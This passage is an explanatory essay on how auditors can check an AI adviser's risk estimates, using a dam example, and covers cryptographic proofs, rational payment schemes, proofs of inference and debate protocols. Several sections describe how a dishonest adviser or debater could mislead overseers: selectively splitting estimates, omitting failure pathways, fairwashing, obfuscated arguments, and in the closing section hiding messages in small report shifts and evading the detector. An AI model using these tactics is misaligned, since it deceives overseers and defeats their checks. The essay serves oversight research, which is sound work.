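The adviser must not know the auditor's choices in advance. If it knew that the auditor would pick 5, it could send a false line that crosses the true line at 5. Cryptographers can turn the conversation into a written proof by computing each question from a scrambled digest of the adviser's earlier messages. Anyone can then check the proof later, but it is reliable only if the adviser lacks the computing power to search for messages that produce questions a false claim would pass.

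### What the proof costs the adviser

With fifty events, the auditor goes through fifty short rounds and evaluates the formula once. The adviser adds up about a million billion combinations in the first round, and the number halves with each round after that, so when *d* is 1 the proof takes about twice as long as counting by brute force. At a billion combinations a second, the proof would take one processor 26 days, or a thousand processors less than an hour. With a hundred events, even a billion such processors would need about 80,000 years.

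An adviser that used a shortcut to find the count may still have to do this much work, because the shortcut may not work for unusual values such as *X* = 5. An adviser that only estimated the count has no exact figure to prove.

Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a proof that needs less computation when the calculation consists of regular layers of simple steps. They apply sum-check to one layer at a time. The adviser's work grows only as a fixed power of the size of the calculation, while the auditor's depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers. This suits a large simulation, because a computer can run many histories of a dam side by side in few layers. The adviser could prove that 30,000 of a million agreed histories ended in failure. The model's failure rate would then be 3 per cent, give or take about 0.03 percentage points. As with importance sampling,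 the auditor should supply the random numbers.

### Paying for the right count

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, replace the proof with a payment. The adviser reports the share *q* of combinations in which the dam fails. The auditor then picks one combination at random, works out whether the dam fails in it, and pays

- 2 − 2(1 − *q*)² if it fails,
- 2 − 2*q*² if it survives.

This payment rule turns the Brier score into a reward, so the adviser's expected pay is highest when it reports the true share. In the example with four combinations, reporting the true share of 75 per cent gives an expected payment of 1.625, while reporting 50 per cent gives 1.5. The auditor draws the outcome from the agreed model, so it can pay the adviser today instead of waiting to see what happens to the real dam.

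In Azar and Micali's method, the auditor never verifies the count and relies entirely on the adviser acting to maximise its pay. This lets the method handle every counting problem of this kind with only one message and no extra computation by the adviser. Under standard assumptions, no ordinary proof with a single message can do as much.

An adviser that answers several linked questions might lie about an early one to make the later ones more profitable. Azar and Micali prevent this by paying far less for each answer than for the one before. To deter lies as small as one percentage point, they would pay about a ten-thousandth as much for each answer as for the previous one.

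### When honesty barely pays

*Rational proofs for quantum computing* (Morimae and Nishimura, 2020) shows that the expected loss from a false report is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of the possible outcomes. An adviser that overstates the chance of failure by 0.01 also understates the chance of survival by 0.01, so its expected loss is 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.0002, out of a maximum payment of 2. With fifty events, miscounting by one combination would cost it less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent, even if the maximum payment were $2.

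Doing the calculation honestly also takes time. If the true share is 40 per cent, an adviser that does the calculation has an expected payment of 1.52. One that says 50 per cent without calculating has an expected payment of 1.50, and it can use the time it saves to collect payments for other guesses.

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, measure this weakness by the adviser's smallest possible loss from a wrong answer, relative to the auditor's budget. They call *u* the utility gap if that loss is always at least 1/*u* of the budget, so a small *u* means a strong incentive. A bigger budget increases the loss, but even with a top payment of $1 million, reporting 0.2 per cent instead of 3 per cent would cost the adviser only $784 on average. A developer with a stake in the decision could easily gain more than that.

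Morimae and Nishimura point out a deeper problem when the adviser sends only a yes or no. If the right answer earned noticeably more, the auditor could run the payment rule many times alone, see which answer earned more on average, and do without the adviser. Such a payment is therefore useful only when the incentive is too small for the auditor to measure. The same problem arises with the dam, even though the adviser reports a number. The difference between 3 and 0.2 per cent is large enough to give the adviser some incentive, but an auditor who can run 1,500 simulated histories can tell those figures apart without the adviser.

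Chen and colleagues get stronger incentives by choosing other problems and an auditor that uses little memory and few random numbers. They can then make a wrong answer cost a fixed share of the budget. Their methods cover some optimisation problems, such as finding the longest path through a network. They also show that if true claims always earn clearly more than false ones, the auditor can stop paying and instead accept each claim with a probability equal to the payment, which gives an ordinary interactive proof.

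Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro prove in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* that no method can combine strong incentives with very short proofs for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. They then assume that the adviser's computing power is limited and build a practical method in which the auditor reads only a few places in the input.

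Questioning several advisers separately can also strengthen the incentive. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) shows that, for a very large class of problems, two advisers and three rounds of messages are enough to make a wrong answer lose them a fixed share of the budget. The advisers share a single payment and may agree on a strategy beforehand, so they can be copies of the same model. This is an advantage over peer prediction, where copies could collude. But the auditor has to stop the advisers from communicating once the questions begin, and there is no limit in the theorem on how much computing power the advisers need.

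### Claims about data the auditor can only sample

Sometimes the adviser's claim is about a dataset. Suppose the adviser holds an archive of dam incidents, sorted into a million possible types by material, age, cause and so on, and claims that 400,000 of these types appear in the archive. The auditor can draw incidents at random but can't read the whole archive.

If incidents fall into *N* possible types, an auditor working alone must sample nearly *N* incidents to estimate how many types occur or how evenly the incidents are spread among them. In 2018, Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur began studying how an untrusted adviser could reduce this number. Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum later found proofs that let the auditor sample only about the square root of *N*, as Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*. For a million types,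 that is roughly 1,000 incidents, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method works for any property that doesn't depend on what the types are called.

These proofs require the auditor to keep some random choices secret. If the adviser can see them all, the best known method needs about *N* to the power of two thirds draws, or 10,000. Secrecy can conflict with privacy, because the auditor's questions may reveal sensitive records to an adviser it doesn't trust. Du and colleagues prove that under very strict privacy rules, secret choices give almost no advantage in a proof with one question and one answer.

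Chiesa and Gur also found that an adviser cannot reduce the number of draws needed to check that all *N* types are equally common. The auditor needs about the square root of *N* draws with or without help. An honest adviser could only describe an even spread, which the auditor already knows how to do, so the auditor could write the adviser's messages itself.

The opposite claim, that the adviser's data are far from evenly spread, is much easier to check. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guessing game for this. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads, it draws an incident from the archive, and on tails, it picks one of the million types at random. It shows the adviser the type, and the adviser guesses how the coin landed. An honest adviser guesses heads if the type is more common in the archive than it would be under an even spread.

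The adviser's best possible success rate is (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. It can guess right 90 per cent of the time at a distance of 0.8, but at most 55 per cent of the time at 0.1. If the auditor plays 20 rounds and accepts when the adviser gets at least 16 right, an honest adviser with a distance of 0.8 passes about 96 per cent of the time. An adviser whose data are almost evenly spread, with a distance of 0.1, passes about 2 per cent of the time. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of types.

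Here the adviser, rather than the medical board imagined by Dwork and colleagues, has to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and its success is the proof that they differ. Canonne and colleagues extend the game to show that data don't fit any distribution in certain families, and to let two data owners show that their data sets differ.

The game doesn't help much with the dam, because it can only show that a distribution differs from a reference, and the adviser needs to show that a probability is right. It is also inefficient for a single small probability. If the auditor's reference is a failure rate of 0.2 per cent and the true rate is 3 per cent, the distance between the two distributions is only 0.028, and the best adviser guesses right 51.4 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that from luck would take about 10,000 rounds, while counting failures in about 200 random records would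 usually be enough to tell the two rates apart.

Other claims are results of a long statistical analysis. An algorithm that learns from data may query the data thousands of times, for example for the average error of its current model, with each query depending on the previous answers. The number of records needed to answer *k* such queries reliably grows roughly with the square root of *k*. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a method in which the adviser publishes all the answers with the result. The auditor reruns the algorithm's steps using those answers and checks each answer against its own data. Because the list is fixed before the auditor looks at its data, the number of records the auditor needs grows only with the logarithm of *k*. For 10,000 queries, the natural logarithm is about 9, while the square root is 100.

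The adviser can publish the certificate once, and any number of auditors can check it without further contact. If the certificate passes, the result is valid for the auditor's own data, with high probability, even if the adviser used different data. An agency could test whether an analysis of the world's dams also holds for its own dams. But the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the precision, so checking averages to within a tenth of a percentage point would take millions of records. The method doesn't save the auditor much computing either. Ngo and Kim show that for some learning tasks, the auditor in a broad class of such proofs must still ask an enormous number of questions.

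### Proving which model gave the answer

An agency that has audited a model needs to know that the estimate it received for the dam came from that model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. A cryptographic proof of execution can prevent this. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and later proves, without having to reveal the weights, that the model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question.

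The proof connects the estimate to the model's past record, but it provides no evidence that the estimate is right. It is as easy to prove that a network trained on bad data calculated 0.2 per cent as to prove that a better network calculated 3 per cent. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, distinguish checking that a computer carried out a given calculation from checking that the calculation does what its users want. Proofs of execution show only that the computer carried out the calculation.

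A dishonest developer could also ask the approved model the same question many times, with different wording or random numbers, and submit a proof only for the answer it prefers. To prevent this, the auditor has to set the exact wording and supply the random numbers.

The computation that proofs require is another obstacle. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that full cryptographic proofs add an overhead of a thousand times the original calculation or more. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), one system takes 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 700-token explanation would take more than a day. Newer systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports about 131 seconds to prove the main steps of processing 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, though it is designed to prove how developers trained a model. *Beyond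 Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered proofs of execution, and that such proofs still took too much computation to use with the largest models.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a spot check that takes less computation. The adviser commits to every intermediate value in the network's calculation, so it can't change them later. The auditor picks a random path from the output back to the input and recomputes only the values along it. Preparing this proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on image classifiers and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the check detected when the adviser used a substantially different model, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. However, these experiments do not rule out a cleverer forgery.

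If two companies run the same model and get different answers, the auditor can find the first step where they disagree by repeated halving. It asks both for their results halfway through, then does the same within the half that contains the first disagreement. For a calculation of a trillion steps, the auditor needs about forty questions to isolate that step, which it can then redo itself. This identifies the false answer as long as one of the companies is honest.

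### Advice with no formal statement to prove

All these proofs need a precise statement that both sides accept, such as "this formula is true in 3 of 4 cases". "This dam has a 3 per cent chance of failing" becomes such a statement only once the agency and the adviser have agreed on a model. If they disagree about whether the model should include earthquakes, they have not yet agreed on what to prove.

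Many of the model's inputs, such as an engineer's judgment that emergency work would come too late in 3 cases out of 10, have no formula behind them. An AI adviser might reach its own figure by reading thousands of inspection reports. To prove that it drew the right conclusion from them, someone would have to specify what probability each possible report should lead to, and nobody has done that for reports in ordinary English. The only exact description of how to get from the reports to a probability is the network's own calculation, and a proof that the network followed it is only a proof of execution.

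Most advice on policy, medicine or business cannot be proved correct as a whole, because people ask for an estimate when they lack a formula. An adviser can still prove the parts that are calculations, such as a flood simulation, if someone separates them from the judgments. For the judgments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that two AI systems argue over smaller and smaller claims, and it relies on human judgment where there is no formal statement to check.

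## Breaking an estimate into claims that can be checked

An auditor who cannot check a whole estimate may still be able to check some of its parts. Splitting the estimate also shows which parts are calculations, which are supported by records and which are guesses.

### Two ways to split the dam estimate

The chain rule gives the probability of a sequence of events by multiplying their conditional probabilities. In the earlier failure chain, the probabilities of a critical reservoir level, seepage, unstopped erosion and late emergency work are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the probability of failure is 0.15 per cent a year.

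The law of total probability divides the future into cases that don't overlap and together cover everything. In the earlier flood example, an extreme flood has a 20 per cent chance of happening within twenty years. The dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the flood comes and a 1.25 per cent chance if it doesn't. The total chance of failure is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.03.

The agency can compare the flood figure with river records, demand a proof of any simulation behind the 10 per cent, and check that the parts are coherent.

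### How errors compound

Suppose an argument has five conditional steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and each figure could be wrong by 0.05 either way. The product is 0.59, but it could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.77. If the errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 0.07. But an adviser that misjudges the strength of the rock may carry that mistake into every step.

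An error of a given size matters more in a small probability, because it changes the product by a larger proportion. An error of 0.05 changes 0.9 by about 6 per cent but changes 0.1 by half. If all four figures in the dam's failure chain were too low by a factor of 1.5, the true chance of failure would be 0.76 per cent a year instead of 0.15. The Bureau of Reclamation tolerates an error of at most a factor of three in the product, so each of the four figures would need to be right within a factor of about 1.3.

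Adding up the probabilities of separate cases is safer, because if each one is correct to within a factor of two, so is the total. This holds only if the list of cases is complete, since a missing case could have any probability.

### Does splitting improve estimates?

Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that splitting a problem into factors helped people estimate extreme and unfamiliar quantities but often made their other estimates less accurate.

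Splitting an event into cases also changes how likely people think it is. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people asked for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause gave an average answer of 58 per cent. Other people gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and those added up to 73 per cent. An adviser could therefore make a dam seem more dangerous by listing many ways it might fail, without exaggerating any of them, and letting the agency's engineers supply the probabilities.

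In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested how subquestions affect AI forecasts, using 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read the results and answered the main question. With the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better in 94.4 per cent of random resamplings of the questions.

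The improvement came from a drop in calibration error, from 0.026 to 0.008. The forecasts' resolving power, which measures how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones, got slightly worse. The subquestions also brought extra research, most of it done two days later, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the question. Gemini was not required to calculate its answer from the subforecasts, so an auditor who confirmed all of them would still not have confirmed the final number.

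A model may also misjudge which subquestions matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define a crux as a subquestion on which a model's separate forecasts of one event disagree, and whose answer could have changed their conclusions. A small OpenAI model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, and was also asked to name the cruxes in advance. When cruxes with the same meaning were grouped, only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both a crux the model had predicted and one found in its forecasts. Randomly reassigning the cruxes between the predicted and found lists would have given 39.2 per cent. For one game, the model expected free throws to matter, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

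The model had read all the scouting reports behind its forecasts, so missing information doesn't explain the mismatch. The mismatch was similar for 15 Metaculus questions, though there the model naming the cruxes had not seen the search results. Looking for cruxes in a single finished forecast worked better than asking for them in advance, but still missed many in the basketball games. An auditor should therefore run the adviser many times and look for the points where its arguments diverge. This will miss any assumption that every run shares, even if the whole estimate depends on it, because such an assumption is not a crux by this definition.

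### How an adviser can exploit the split

The adviser will often choose the split, because the agency lacks the knowledge to do it. To lower the dam's twenty-year figure from 3 per cent to about 0.2, the adviser only has to halve each link in the failure chain:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.000094, or 0.0094 per cent a year.

An engineer reviewing the claims one by one might accept each figure as a reasonable difference of opinion. With more claims, a smaller distortion in each produces the same overall error. If the estimate were a product of fifty claims, each would have to be only about 5 per cent too low, such as 85 per cent instead of 90. The auditor would need about 360 comparable cases to tell those two figures apart.

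The adviser could instead put the whole error where checking is hardest. It can accurately report the reservoir levels, the seepage rate and the chance of stopping the erosion, then say that emergency work would come too late 2 per cent of the time when the correct figure is 30. Every figure the agency can compare with records will be right, but the overall estimate will be too low by a factor of fifteen.

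Random checks can easily miss a single false claim, as they could in the drilling example. An auditor who checks ten of fifty claims has a 20 per cent chance of checking the false one, and would have to check 45 to have a 90 per cent chance.

An adviser can distort an estimate even more simply by leaving out a pathway, because the auditor then has no false figure to find. If the adviser never mentions earthquakes, each claim it makes about floods and seepage may still be correct. The auditor can require a category for all other causes, but people are bad at judging how probable such categories are. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1978, people used a diagram of reasons why a car might not start to estimate the probability of each. When the researchers removed major branches, people raised their figure for "all other problems" by far too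 little. An agency would do better to draw up its own list of causes from past dam failures, or to have a second adviser write one without seeing the first adviser's list.

### Revising a number as arguments arrive

Some researchers want to formalise how an estimate should change when someone points out a new consideration. They study heuristic estimators, procedures that take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess. Unlike a proof, an argument can be overturned by a later one. The estimator treats two things as independent until an argument shows a connection between them.

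Suppose a dam's main gate and its backup gate each have a 10 per cent chance of jamming in a storm. The estimator first puts the chance that both jam at 1 per cent. An adviser then points out that both gates depend on one power line, which fails in 5 per cent of storms and jams both gates when it does. The estimate rises to about 5.3 per cent. An argument about a standby generator might lower it again.

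*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies the requirement that a heuristic estimator's errors be unpredictable. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory general estimator. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient estimator can estimate every sum as the total of its terms' estimates, stay consistent with every proof, and always keep its probabilities between 0 and 1.

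A more serious problem is that the adviser may choose which arguments to present. It could lead the agency to believe an estimate of 1 per cent by leaving out the power line. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that estimates can be systematically wrong when an adversary picks the arguments, and that hearing from two competing debaters doesn't fix this.

An example shows how two debaters can mislead an estimator with true statements. Suppose the estimator is trying to work out the sum of 1,000 hidden numbers. Ten of them are 50 and the other 990 are −1, so the sum is −490. The estimator counts every number it hasn't seen as zero, and each debater may reveal ten. If one reveals all the 50s and the other reveals ten of the −1s, the estimate is +490. The debater with a few strong points wins, even though the other's many weak points outweigh them in total.

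A person might discount the 50s after noticing that the debater had picked them out. A heuristic estimator, as the 2022 paper defines it, cannot do this because it makes no assumptions about how anyone selected the arguments. The 2024 paper discusses a partial remedy called surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for each computation it presents. This favours short explanations over long lists of results and could help in the search for good arguments, but according to the paper, selected arguments could still mislead the estimator.

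### Recursive debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the recursive form, a debater splits its claim into subclaims and the opponent disputes one of them. The debater then splits that subclaim, and they continue until the dispute is about something the judge can check directly. A few rounds can narrow a huge argument to a single step, much as repeated halving settles a dispute over a long calculation.

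*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software. One system writes a large program and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They trace the disagreement to one call to an outside library, then to the version installed on the company's computers. The judge looks up the version number without having to read the program.

The debaters can't always avoid recursion by writing out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may have a short way of reaching its answer, while a version that people could follow is too long even for the system to produce.

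*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human debaters and judges, often on physics questions. They found ways to stop several tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They prevented this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. But they found no solution to what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is.

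Suppose the water leaking from a dam proves that exactly one of its 1,000 foundation sections contains a cavity but doesn't show which one. A dishonest adviser claims there is no cavity. It divides the foundation into ten blocks of 100 sections and claims each block is sound. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which to dispute. The adviser then divides the disputed block into ten, and after three rounds the judge drills into a single section. The opponent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the cavity.

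Barnes and Christiano give a similar example with the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factors below a certain size and none above it. Anyone who could reliably say which half of that claim was wrong could factor the number.

They also describe a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer it is defending is right and about 50 per cent likely if that answer is wrong. It then argues for the subclaim in the same way, one level down. After many repetitions, it has probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

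The judge cannot simply distrust every argument like this, because honest ones can look the same. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. In Barnes and Christiano's honest examples, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a basic claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. If each of a hundred independent steps had a 99 per cent chance of being right, all of them would be right only 37 per cent of the time.

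### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to find the mistake and only has to give reasonable probabilities. The adviser acts as the prover, a second AI system acts as the estimator, and a person judges the last claim. A debate runs as follows:

- The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
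- The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims and states how they determine the answer.
- The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which covers every combination of true and false.
- A trusted random device draws one combination from that distribution, and the protocol works out whether the main claim would then be true. On average, this gives the probability that the estimator's new figures imply for the main claim.
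- If the implied probability differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
- The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the figure to test in the next round.
- In the last round, the person's judgment takes the place of the estimator's implied probability.

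The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these rounds. The prover also receives a small opening reward when its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so that the prover gains more from catching the estimator late than it lost in earlier rounds.

In the cavity example, the estimator gives the whole foundation a 0 per cent chance of being sound. It gives each of the ten blocks a 90 per cent chance, with exactly one unsound. It gives each part of whichever block the prover picks a 99 per cent chance, and each single section 99.9 per cent. Each set of figures implies exactly the figure before it, so the prover gains nothing on average until the last round. If the prover then claims that 99.9 per cent is too low, it gains 0.001 when the section is sound, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 when the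 drill hits the cavity. The false claim therefore gains the prover nothing on average, even though the estimator never finds the cavity.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of rounds before the final one, and let *ρ* be the factor by which the stakes rise. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns on average at least

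1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1)

on nearly every question, however much computing power the estimator uses against it. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/*ρ*^(*d* + 1),

plus a small error. A prover that is wrong on a tenth of questions would therefore earn at least about a tenth less than an honest one. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the bound on its work grows by a factor of more than eight with each additional subclaim per round, so the method is practical only if each split has few parts.

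A suitable argument has to be stable. It is *ρ*-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, however the errors are related. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies support. The majority would be overturned if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. If each favourable study were wrong with probability one quarter, and the errors were related so that exactly a quarter of these studies were always wrong, the majority would always be overturned. The argument is therefore 4-stable.

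The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim conditional on the ones before it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes that version. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability, and the estimator now states a joint distribution. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper later, found the error and repaired the proof.

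The difference matters because errors can come in bunches. Suppose a claim is true if at least three of five pieces of evidence are correct. If each piece has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the ones before it, at least three will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if only the overall chance for each piece is limited to 10 per cent, errors could always occur in groups of three, and the conclusion could fail almost 17 per cent of the time. An estimator can invent bunched errors, so the definition has to allow for them.

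### A true argument that loses

The protocol can reject a correct argument that depends on every one of its steps. Suppose the prover truthfully claims that a spillway gate will open in a flood because its power, controls, motor, cable and guide rails will all work. The stakes double each round, and the person can check any one of the five parts.

If the estimator honestly gives the claim a 100 per cent chance, the prover earns the opening reward of 0.25. A dishonest estimator says 0 per cent instead, then gives each of the five parts an 80 per cent chance of working and says that exactly one will fail. These figures are consistent with 0 per cent for the gate, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison. In the last round the prover can show that one part works, but the estimator had already given that part 80 per cent, so this earns only 0.2. That is less than the 0.25 the prover would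 have earned from an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by lying.

Suppose the prover has five separate pieces of evidence that the gate works, and any three would be enough. To stay consistent with its estimate of 0 per cent, the estimator must rule out three or more of them holding at once, so the probabilities it gives the five pieces can average no more than 40 per cent. The prover can then earn at least 0.6 by showing that one of them holds. If the estimator instead tells the truth about the evidence, it contradicts its earlier estimate and the prover earns 0.5.

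| Average payoff to an honest prover | All five parts must work | Any three of five are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator says 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estimator says 0% | 0.20 | at least 0.50 |

The chain does even worse with more rounds. If each part of the gate depended on five smaller parts, and each of those on five more, the estimator would lose only 0.008 by telling the lie but about 0.06 by answering honestly. Mathematical proofs have the same structure, since one wrong step can invalidate them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving mathematical claims to formal proof checkers and debating only the rest.

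Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it may happen often. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Barnes calls the stability condition "pretty strong", because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Barnes also says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but they leave open whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent. For example, two inspection reports on a dam may look independent even though both rely on the same faulty gauge.

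### Using the protocol on an adviser

The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't show that the prover is right about any particular dam. It is meant for training AI systems, where the prover learns over many debates that correct answers earn the most reward.

The estimator must also have roughly the same knowledge as the prover. Irving writes in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. Two copies of one model could meet this condition if both had the same files, but an adviser with private sensors inside the dam would not meet it unless it shared its readings with the estimator.

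Someone also has to judge the final claim correctly. A debate about an estimate of 3 per cent might end with how often emergency crews arrive too late, and a human judge may know the answer no better than the debaters. Irving accepts that systematic human bias could undermine the whole approach, for example if people rate every optimistic claim as probable.

Even if these conditions hold, training may not produce the estimator that the theorem needs. The proof shows that this estimator exists by constructing it with an algorithm that nobody can run, because every step requires the correct answers.

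### Experiments with language models

Earlier experiments in which language models both argued and judged gave some signs that debate makes verdicts more accurate. But Irving wrote in 2025 that such experiments had been too weak to detect the obfuscated arguments problem.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. The prover and the estimator started as copies of one 1-billion-parameter Llama model and debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Stronger models replaced the human judge. Training rewarded the estimator for lowering its Brier score, and the prover for correct answers and for exposing the estimator's mistakes.

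Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the 3-billion-parameter prover produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave each subclaim a probability near 50 per cent, although it could access the passage.

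Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training can't learn what the protocol's incentives reward, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence for the second conclusion is thin. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest was trained for only 120 steps. The prover also couldn't split claims sensibly, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a prover splits them deceptively. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise and that they didn't measure it. They recommend first training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, then adding the prover.

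### What an honest debater can still disclose

A debater that wins with accurate claims may still use the debate for another purpose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater truthfully shows that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which nobody asked about. An adviser arguing truthfully about a dam could cast suspicion on a particular contractor in the same way.

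Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a different protocol, debate with cross-examination. One debater works through a long calculation that involves chance, reporting the probability of each result before a random draw decides it. The opponent can object to any report, and the judge checks only the reports that draw an objection. The check relies on a limited sample, so it has to tolerate small errors.

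The debater can use that tolerance to send a message. It makes every report slightly too high if some hidden fact is true, and slightly too low if it is false. The shifts are too small for an objection to succeed, so the debater wins about as often as before. But they make certain results a little more common, and over a long debate, someone who reads the results can work out the hidden fact. The information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. The theorem that protects the debater's chance of winning allows shifts of at most about 0.04 percentage points, so a clear message would take millions of steps. A debater could send one in far fewer steps by choosing which true evidence to present.

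As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object to the average error over many recent steps. Averaging over 256 steps catches steady shifts down to about the largest size that the theorem allows. A debater who makes such shifts then wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest debater still wins at least 60 per cent. The judge has to do more work, and smaller shifts can still get through. The remedy also detects only steady shifts in one direction, so a debater could presumably avoid detection by alternating high and low reports in a pattern agreed with the reader.
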